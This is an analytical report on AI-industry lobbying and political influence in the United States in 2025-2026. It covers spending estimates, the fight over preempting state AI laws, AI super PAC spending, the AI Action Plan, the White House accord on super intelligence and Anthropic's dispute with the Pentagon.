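Journalists and campaign groups have published very different totals for AI lobbying, mostly because they count different things. The largest comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (March 2026), which found that lobbying firms received almost $130 million in 2025 for AI-related work. Bloomberg Government searched the firms' reports for a long list of keywords and added up the income on every report that matched.

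The $130 million total excludes the reports that companies file for themselves, so it misses the cost of in-house lobbyists. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) gives an idea of how large that cost can be: Microsoft paid outside firms $772,000 for lobbying that touched on AI in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the nearly $2.4 million it spent on all lobbying. But the total also includes the full fee from any report that mentions AI among other issues, and the keywords include "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses". Nobody knows whether the spending left out is larger than the extra spending included.

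Even Bloomberg Government's figures do not form a single series. Oprysko cites its later estimate of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent from a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But in its March analysis, Bloomberg Government had described $37.2 million, in the fourth quarter of 2025, as a record. It must have counted differently in the two analyses, so combining their figures would exaggerate the growth.

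The Project On Government Oversight added up all lobbying spending by three companies, whether or not it concerned AI. Its third-quarter total of $7.5 million looks too high. The group reports a 23 percent rise from the previous quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for that quarter add up to $4.4 million. The most likely explanation is that the group also counted reports from outside lobbying firms, whose fees the companies must already include in their own totals. If so, its growth rates are more reliable than its dollar figures, because the same double counting affects every period.

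The website Legis1 gives Anthropic a total of $4.94 million by adding $1.02 million in outside firms' fees to the $3.92 million in the company's own reports since March 2024. Of those fees, only the ones from before Anthropic began filing its own reports should be included.

Published figures also differ because some cover a single company and others cover its parent. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One gives $5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet. The gap is probably due to lobbying by Alphabet's other companies, such as the self-driving car business Waymo. Some differences are mistakes. Issue One's subheading assigns $41.8 million of spending by technology companies and their trade associations to the second quarter alone, but its text makes clear that the sum covers six months.

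Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted lobbyists by searching lobbying reports for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, had worked on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022.

They also counted lobbyist-client pairs, so a lobbyist with five AI clients counts five times. There were 1,672 pairs in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025. Pairs measure activity better than a count of lobbyists, which doesn't change when a lobbyist already working on AI takes on more AI clients. But the number of pairs is easily mistaken for the number of lobbyists. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, reported that 6,110 lobbyists were working on AI, which would be 45 percent of the profession. The same article elsewhere gives the correct share, 26 percent.

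Both counts treat a lobbyist who mentioned AI in one report the same as one who worked on nothing else. They also miss people who lobbied on AI but described it in other words. Tanglis and O'Grady suspect, for example, that some filers who listed "energy infrastructure" were lobbying about data centres. The counts are good evidence that AI has become a common subject of lobbying, but a poor measure of how much time lobbyists spend on it.

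### Developers and other lobbies

OpenAI and Anthropic are still small lobbyists compared with older technology companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that together they spent $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, while seven established technology companies, including Nvidia and Tesla, spent $21.25 million. But the two developers' combined spending has grown relative to Meta's, from a third as much in the third quarter of 2025 to just over half as much in the second quarter of 2026.

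Anthropic may have spent more than Meta on AI lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Meta's lobbyists also work on child safety, privacy and encryption, while nearly everything Anthropic lobbies on concerns AI. Anthropic spent more on AI if less than a third of Meta's spending that quarter went to AI, but the filings don't show what share did.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses of every kind, had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Tanglis and O'Grady's list of the largest clients, which goes down to those with 28 lobbyists, includes hospitals, retailers and weapons manufacturers but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Software and services companies made up less than a third of corporate lobbying on AI, measured in pairs, although that category excludes Meta and Google.

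Corporate clients and their trade associations accounted for 82 percent of all pairs. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients accounted for the other 18 percent. The corporate clients and trade associations did not all want what AI developers wanted. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members want stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. Bloomberg Government also found that the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid outside firms more than Anthropic did.

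According to Truthout, groups concerned with civil rights or the risks of AI have much less money than the larger defence and technology firms, which may each report millions of dollars a year. One group, based in Dover, Delaware, lobbies on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Its unusually detailed second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists about 20 bills and seven lobbyists, two of them former members of Congress. It even includes something close to a request for federal funding of research on AI alignment and control.

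Lobbying reports do not cover all the money companies spend on politics. AI developers, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), and none of it counts as lobbying expenses. Advice can also fall outside the lobbying disclosure law. Bloomberg Government reports that the defence company TurbineOne uses the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners for help with its message on AI. The firm has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so its fees for this work do not appear in any lobbying report.

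### Positions and effects

Five of the bills in the Dover group's report also appear in Anthropic's for the same quarter: the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act and the annual defence authorisation bill. The reports don't show whether the two organisations were on the same side, opposed each other or wanted different amendments, so a researcher would have to check public statements, letters or testimony. The reports also don't name the officials contacted, so a researcher cannot compare AI companies' contacts with senators' later votes.

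Spending totals can be misleading because the reports don't include companies' positions. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that all the money was on the side of no regulation, but the same article notes that companies' positions vary and that some favour more oversight. OpenAI, for example, publicly supported a Senate bill in 2024 that would have authorised an AI safety institute to set national standards. Its lobbying spending that year may have helped the bill or gone mostly towards something else.

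Rising spending coincided with very different results for Nvidia and Anthropic. Nvidia's lobbying budget in 2025 was seven times its 2024 level, and the White House reversed a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* presents such decisions as rewards for the largest spenders. Anthropic's budget roughly quadrupled in 2025 and kept growing in 2026, but the administration moved to designate the company a national security threat and then restricted access to its newest models. Part of Anthropic's extra spending was probably a response to these disputes rather than a cause of them. Officials may have had their own reasons in both cases, so the budgets alone don't show whether lobbying worked for Nvidia or backfired for Anthropic.

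## The US dispute over barring state AI laws

In 2025 several of the largest AI companies asked the federal government to preempt, or override, state AI laws, and Congress voted on a proposal to do so. The dispute is a better test of lobbying than total spending because the companies' requests, the votes and the resulting texts are public and dated. Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so preemption without a federal replacement would remove most of the binding rules that American developers face at home.

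### What developers asked for

In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state AI laws. Google also made a submission that month, asking for federal legislation to prevent a patchwork of state rules, especially on frontier models.

Anthropic opposed a blanket ban on state AI laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly. He wanted a federal rule requiring developers to publish how they test their models for serious risks, and accepted that such a rule could override state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore disagreed more about what should apply until Washington set the rules than about whether it should eventually set them.

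OpenAI and Anthropic had already disagreed over California's safety bills. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

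The next year's bill, SB 53, required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The bill probably required little new work from Anthropic, which already published its own safety framework. Still, its endorsement shows that the industry had no single position on state laws.

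### The moratorium in Congress

The House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the 2025 budget bill, which it passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May. According to *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the final House text covered state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI systems in interstate commerce but exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. The vote is weak evidence of support for the moratorium because the same bill contained the president's tax cuts.

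Officials from both parties opposed the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. The union federation AFL-CIO and the child-safety group Common Sense Media also opposed it. Senate negotiators responded by tying the moratorium to broadband funding, shortening it to five years and exempting some laws on child safety and consumer protection. Public Citizen called these exemptions meaningless because the new text still barred any state law that placed an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems.

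The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

Republicans were circulating similar language again by November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but their leaders left it out in early December. Preemption had now failed twice in a Congress that the president's party controlled.

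### The executive order and the courts

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department announced a litigation task force to do this on 9 January 2026, according to *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, by the law firm Baker Botts. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws by 11 March and to restrict broadband funding for states that kept them. According to S&P Global, billions of dollars in funding were at risk.

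An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges, one case at a time, that a state law breaches the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. The Commerce Department missed its deadline, and the list had still not appeared by late April, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued on 9 April 2026 to block a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination that was due to take effect on 30 June. The Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. It argued that the law itself compels discrimination based on race, sex and religion, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Colorado then agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a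 preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block enforcement. No other developer is known to have received this provisional benefit.

xAI fared worse in a second case, over a Minnesota law banning AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. The law set penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that the ban violated free speech. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September the judge refused to block the law.

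AI Challenge Watch's case page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, attributes the refusal mainly to xAI's three-month delay in suing and its failure to show irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* adds that the judge thought the state's interest in protecting the public clearly outweighed the company's. The refusal was only partly about the state's power to regulate AI. xAI appealed the same day.

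The order did not stop states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning six months earlier.

### The bills of 2026

Earlier proposals in Congress would simply have blocked state AI laws, but the main bills in 2026 offered federal safety rules in exchange. On 4 June, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year.

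Lori Trahan's office (2026) said the draft would override laws that specifically regulate model development, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could also override three states' laws on frontier developers.

Unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected within days, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Progressives in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts also criticized her, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

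In July the two sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption. It would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. The advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to a press release archived by Capitol Releases.

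Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, remained critical, pointing out in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would begin at once, while the market for independent auditors would take years to develop. The revised bill would override fewer state laws than the June draft, but its preemption would have no end date instead of expiring after three years.

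*What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, collected praise for the bill from nine organisations, mostly think tanks and AI safety groups, but quoted no frontier developer. Developers may have taken a position on the bill elsewhere, but nothing in the release suggests that Trahan wanted to present the bill as something they had asked for.

Senate negotiators had their own draft by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that it would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block dangerous models, and override state AI laws. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the end of November 2026, and state laws remained in force except where a court or a state had suspended them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the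 Electronic Privacy Information Center, which has contested each federal attempt since the executive order, still maintained that neither the president nor an agency could erase state laws.

### Election spending

Companies and their executives can also try to change who sits in Congress, and much of the money they give to do so goes through super PACs. These groups may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as they disclose their donors and do not coordinate with campaigns (cainhillier, *Capitol Hill Climbing*, 2026). Certain non-profits can give to super PACs without naming their own donors, so a super PAC's disclosed donor may be an organisation whose backers are secret.

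Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million covers money given to super PACs and non-profits linked to the industry. AI super PACs spent much less on individual races, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The larger figure therefore overstates how much money went into campaigning to voters.

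Two opposed networks did most of the spending.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25m each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei ($1m); Anthropic, through an affiliated non-profit |
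| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1m against him | About $15m for him |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Such a donation can still help a network by paying for its other work. Brockman, OpenAI's president, donated his own money, so his donations are evidence of what he wants but not necessarily of the company's position.

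The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district in June 2026. One candidate, state assembly member Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for frontier developers. Sledge put the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million in all primaries. Stan's figures for the same race add up to about $23 million.

Leading the Future had helped oppose Bores, a prominent author of state AI rules. He finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and did not oppose regulation. The result does not show that the group's advertising beat Bores, because more AI money was spent for him than against him. Bores told Sledge that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue.

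The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

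Overall win rates are a poor measure of such spending, because a group can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by 4 November. About $170 million of the combined spending came from crypto groups, though, so this record is stronger evidence about them than about AI developers.

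Losing candidates might have done even worse without the AI money. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voters were angry about data centres and that Democrats won control of Congress. Republicans with AI backing therefore faced a difficult year however much the networks spent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

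The threat of spending could matter more than the results. A state legislator who watched the campaign against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and no election filing would record that decision. Detecting this effect would require interviewing legislators or comparing the bills they introduced before and after the primary. Even the money is sometimes hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's reporting, says the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

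### Does the executive order count as influence?

Companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws did not succeed, despite record lobbying budgets and a Republican majority. This outcome runs against Campaign Legal Center's argument that corporations tend to get the policies they have paid for. It fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that greater resources do not reliably bring success. It also fits the advantage that existing policy usually has, which here favored the states.

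The executive order gave these companies part of what they wanted. The companies gained almost nothing legally, because state laws remained in place. They did gain something from the pressure on states not to enforce those laws, and xAI gained the most.

But the administration had its own reasons. David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI, argued that the Colorado law forces models to alter truthful output for the sake of diversity policies, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Officials who opposed such policies in general might have targeted the law without any lobbying. The order also singled out Colorado's law four months before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot explain that choice, though private conversations before December still could.

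Shared language does not settle the matter either. OpenAI, Google and the administration all objected to state-by-state regulation, and Jay Obernolte's office also promised to prevent a "patchwork" of state rules in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The word is too common in American arguments about federal law to be good evidence of copying.

Process tracing would require dated drafts of the order and any comments companies sent on them. A draft that added the litigation task force just after a developer proposed one would be strong evidence of industry influence, especially if officials had previously planned to leave the matter to Congress. A message showing that officials singled out Colorado's law before hearing from any company would be evidence against such influence. Researchers could also compare the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws with dated company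 complaints and check whether officials had other reasons to pick the same laws.

There is better public evidence that critics changed the FRONTIER Act. They objected to the June draft's preemption, the sponsors narrowed it within seven weeks, and Trahan's office credited feedback from stakeholders. However, her office wrote that account to advertise wide support, and "stakeholders" could include developers. The bill also resembles the federal transparency rule Amodei had proposed a year earlier, which would replace state ones. Anthropic would therefore score well on preference attainment if the bill became law, whether or not its lobbying had helped.

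## The US AI Action Plan and the White House accord

The White House can set AI policy without waiting for Congress, and it left a much fuller public record of industry input for its AI Action Plan than for its later accord. Before publishing the plan in July 2025, the administration invited public comments and posted the more than 10,000 it received online, so anyone can compare what AI developers requested with the final text. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a one-page agreement with six companies, had no comment period. Most of what outsiders know about its drafting comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

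### Requests and results in the Action Plan

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight on his first day back in office, ending a requirement that companies share safety test results with the government (CGTN, 2026). Three days later he told his advisers to write an AI plan within 180 days. The White House science office asked for comments in February 2025, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all sent submissions in March. The finished plan, *Winning the Race*, recommended more than 90 actions to federal agencies.

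| Issue | What developers asked for | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | OpenAI: relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. Google: federal legislation to prevent a patchwork | Agencies to weigh a state's AI rules when awarding some funds; no general override | Mostly refused |
| Copyright | OpenAI, Google and Meta: legal protection for training models on copyrighted or publicly available material | Nothing on training | Not addressed |
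| Export controls | Anthropic: tighter limits on chip sales and more enforcement. Google: lighter burdens on US cloud companies | Stricter enforcement, plus packages of American technology for allies | Partly granted |
| Open models | Meta: support for models that anyone can download and modify | Federal support; developers decide what to release | Granted |
| Testing of models | Anthropic: strong federal capacity to test for national security risks. OpenAI: voluntary testing through a single federal contact | Federal security testing in partnership with developers; no duty to take part | Largely granted |

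The plan gave developers less of what they wanted on state laws than on any other issue. It came three weeks after the Senate voted down a moratorium on such laws, and it left states free to pass "prudent" ones. The executive order against state laws followed five months later.

A text comparison gives an incomplete picture on copyright. Trump said at the plan's launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. The plan contains no such policy, but it could not have settled the matter, because courts decide whether training counts as fair use under existing law. The plan's silence also suited developers better than a recommendation that they pay for licences would have.

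The developers disagreed about export controls, so almost any decision would have matched somebody's request. Anthropic wanted to keep and tighten a Biden-era rule that capped chip exports by country. Google complained that the rule burdened American cloud providers, and the administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Anthropic also asked for limits on the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The administration restricted the chip in April, but told Nvidia about a week before publishing the plan that it would allow sales again. Someone scoring only the plan's text would credit Anthropic with partial success on export controls, even though the administration had just agreed to allow sales of the chip Anthropic specifically wanted restricted.

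On most of the points developers won, the government already agreed with them. In July 2024, Biden's Commerce Department advised against restricting open models. The federal AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August, and the Trump administration kept the institute under a new name. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in a Paris speech in February 2025, a month before the developers' submissions arrived.

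Industry more plausibly influenced specific measures that officials had not already adopted, such as the plan's proposal to check where exported chips end up. But that idea could also have come from a bill on chip location that senators introduced in May. Anthropic wrote on the day the plan was published that many of the recommendations matched its submission. This is good evidence that the two agreed, but it doesn't show that the submission influenced the plan, and Anthropic has an interest in appearing effective.

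Some of the plan is hard to trace to any developer. For example, it recommends that the government buy large language models only from companies that keep them free of "ideological bias", which gives developers extra work. Officials had political aims of their own, but industry could also have influenced their views before the consultation opened, through campaign contacts or conversations that the submitted comments wouldn't record.

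### Evidence in public comments

The Action Plan's request for comment was one of many that the federal government has issued on AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 such requests from 10 agencies. Each request had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. Together they drew 13,698 comments. The study excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with copies of mass-campaign letters and a few other files. This left 2,664 comments.

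They then used a language model to find the sources each commenter cited. The model found between 81 and 90 percent of the citations in 101 hand-labelled documents, depending on format, but about a fifth of what it flagged was wrong. The team sorted the sources by type and compared groups of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Legal sources |
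|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | 1.2* |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Citations per comment of equal length, with business set at 1. An asterisk marks a difference from business that could be due to chance.*

Businesses cited sources less than any other kind of organisation did, and they mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies send informal comments and leave the legal argument to their associations. If that is right, the business figures alone understate how much evidence industry supplies.

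Tran and colleagues mainly asked whether public comments allow information capture. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses this term for regulated companies gaining an advantage by submitting so much technical material to an agency that only they can master it. If AI companies were doing this, their comments should contain more technical literature than those of universities or campaign groups, but they contain less. The team therefore finds little support for the claim that comments alone allow capture, though it notes that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

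The finding is a reasonable objection to one theory of capture, but citations are a rough measure of information. A developer can describe unpublished tests of its own model, giving an agency information nobody else can supply, without citing anything. The "website" category could include companies' technical reports as well as news articles. The business group also includes companies of every kind, not just frontier developers.

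Citing many sources doesn't make a commenter impartial either. The paper's title refers to a distinction between "issue advocates", who push one policy, and "honest brokers", who widen the range of options. Tran and colleagues put civil society groups among the honest brokers because the groups cited many kinds of evidence. But the data don't include the policies that commenters supported, and a campaign group can cite varied evidence while pushing a single policy, such as a ban.

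Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups did, as an earlier study of the food industry had found. About half of business comments did so at least once, a share not reliably different from that of other groups. Just 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55 percent of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research papers, 64 percent were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and they treat it as a question for further research.

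Removing the mass-campaign letters also removed most signs of how strongly the public felt. The paper reproduces two versions of one such letter, from an animator and a small-business owner. Both wrote that OpenAI and Google threatened their livelihoods by demanding exceptions to copyright law. Leaving the letters out makes sense in a study of evidence, and earlier research suggests that mass campaigns rarely change rules. But without them, the 2,664 comments mainly represent organised interests.

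### Do agencies follow business comments?

Tran and colleagues could not test whether any of this evidence changed a decision, because many of the requests had not led to regulation. Findings from other fields conflict. The earliest studies they review found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters. Later studies by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and her co-authors, who had more data, found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules.

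Alexander Love is more sceptical in a 2026 study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the time that agencies cited a public comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text. They often cited comments that they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks agencies do this because they expect lawsuits and want a record that they considered every serious argument.

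Both findings could be true, because about a third of the citations in Love's study came with a change, and businesses could have won more than their share of those changes. Still, an agency's respectful discussion of a company's comment is poor evidence that the company got its way.

The results on citations are also compatible with Yackee's. Businesses may sway agencies while citing little if officials care more about other things, such as the risk of a lawsuit or the practical detail a company can provide. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations, both of which a company can offer from its own operations.

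This research applies only loosely to the Action Plan. An agency that proposes a binding rule must by law consider the comments it receives, and it normally explains its response in writing. The Action Plan was a set of recommendations, so the White House had no such duty and did not answer the submissions individually. Researchers can compare what the submissions requested with the final plan, but they have no official account of how the requests affected it.

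### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of six companies agreed the Accord on Super Intelligence over lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The White House lists the last as SpaceX, xAI's parent company. The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties and mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely.

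The accord's original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

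These promises are specific enough for outsiders to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but much less useful for checking whether the audit is any good, because the companies hire their own auditors and the standards are internal. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the promises set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

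Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, one of the signatories, apparently wrote the first draft. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation involving Zuckerberg at a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that he sat next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, at the dinner. He then discussed principles with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

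| Stage | Public evidence | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation at the state dinner | News reports, unnamed sources | Any official note |
| Drafting | News reports, unnamed sources | The drafts and the changes each side requested |
| Lunch on 29 September | Final text, signatories, official photographs | Minutes |
| Meeting on 3 December | White House statement; press reports of which officials attended | Minutes; what the companies proposed or refused |

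Lobbying reports, which rarely list chief executives, will not fill these gaps. Meta's filing for the quarter could list AI and the White House without any sign that Zuckerberg had drafted a national agreement.

Freedom of information law is also of limited help. It does not cover Congress, which rules out the Speaker's papers, and the Presidential Records Act closes White House papers to such requests until five years after a president leaves office, or 2034 for a term ending in January 2029. Requests for the task force's records have a better chance. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, and Michael Kratsios, who attended in December, runs the White House science office. Both offices are subject to the law, though they can withhold internal deliberations. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force formally adopted a charter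 in October, so it should have at least some records to request.

Like the accord, the voluntary framework for government review of frontier models drew complaints about secrecy. The framework resulted from an executive order Trump signed in June 2026. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), signed by advocates, asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process.

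If the reports about Zuckerberg are accurate, they are stronger evidence of influence than anything in the Action Plan's comment file. They describe a company executive proposing a text and the president signing a version of it within days. Up to eight people confirmed or supplied parts of the story to two news organisations, or fewer if any spoke to both. Readers can't judge these people's motives, and some may have wanted to give Zuckerberg the credit or the blame. A dated copy of the draft would show how much of the final wording came from Meta and how much from officials.

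Even then, it would be hard to tell which way Meta had moved policy. Zuckerberg's draft added commitments, however weak, if the administration would otherwise have done nothing, but the accord may have replaced binding rules if the administration was close to supporting them. Basu describes the accord as formalising self-regulation in response to a run of serious safety failures, and the administration already preferred voluntary measures, so it is more likely that the draft added commitments. But the accord could make a later law less likely by giving politicians a reason to wait. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", a phrase Zuckerberg also used, while David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

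Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing in court to the same administration. In July 2025, the month the Action Plan was released, the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier on security grounds.

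A federal appeals court upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled against a parallel designation made under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

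Anthropic had a large contract, a fast-growing lobbying budget and models that the military wanted, but it failed to keep two restrictions on their use. This is strong evidence that a leading developer can lose to the government on a matter it cares about a great deal, and it counts against accounts in which frontier developers simply dictate US policy.

Anthropic's exclusion is weaker evidence about the industry as a whole. Anthropic was unusually at odds with the administration, and its competitors stood to gain military business from its exclusion. A government can punish one company while giving others much of what they want. The restrictions Anthropic sought would also have limited the government's conduct, so officials had strong reason to resist them, whereas the accord imposed no obligations on them.

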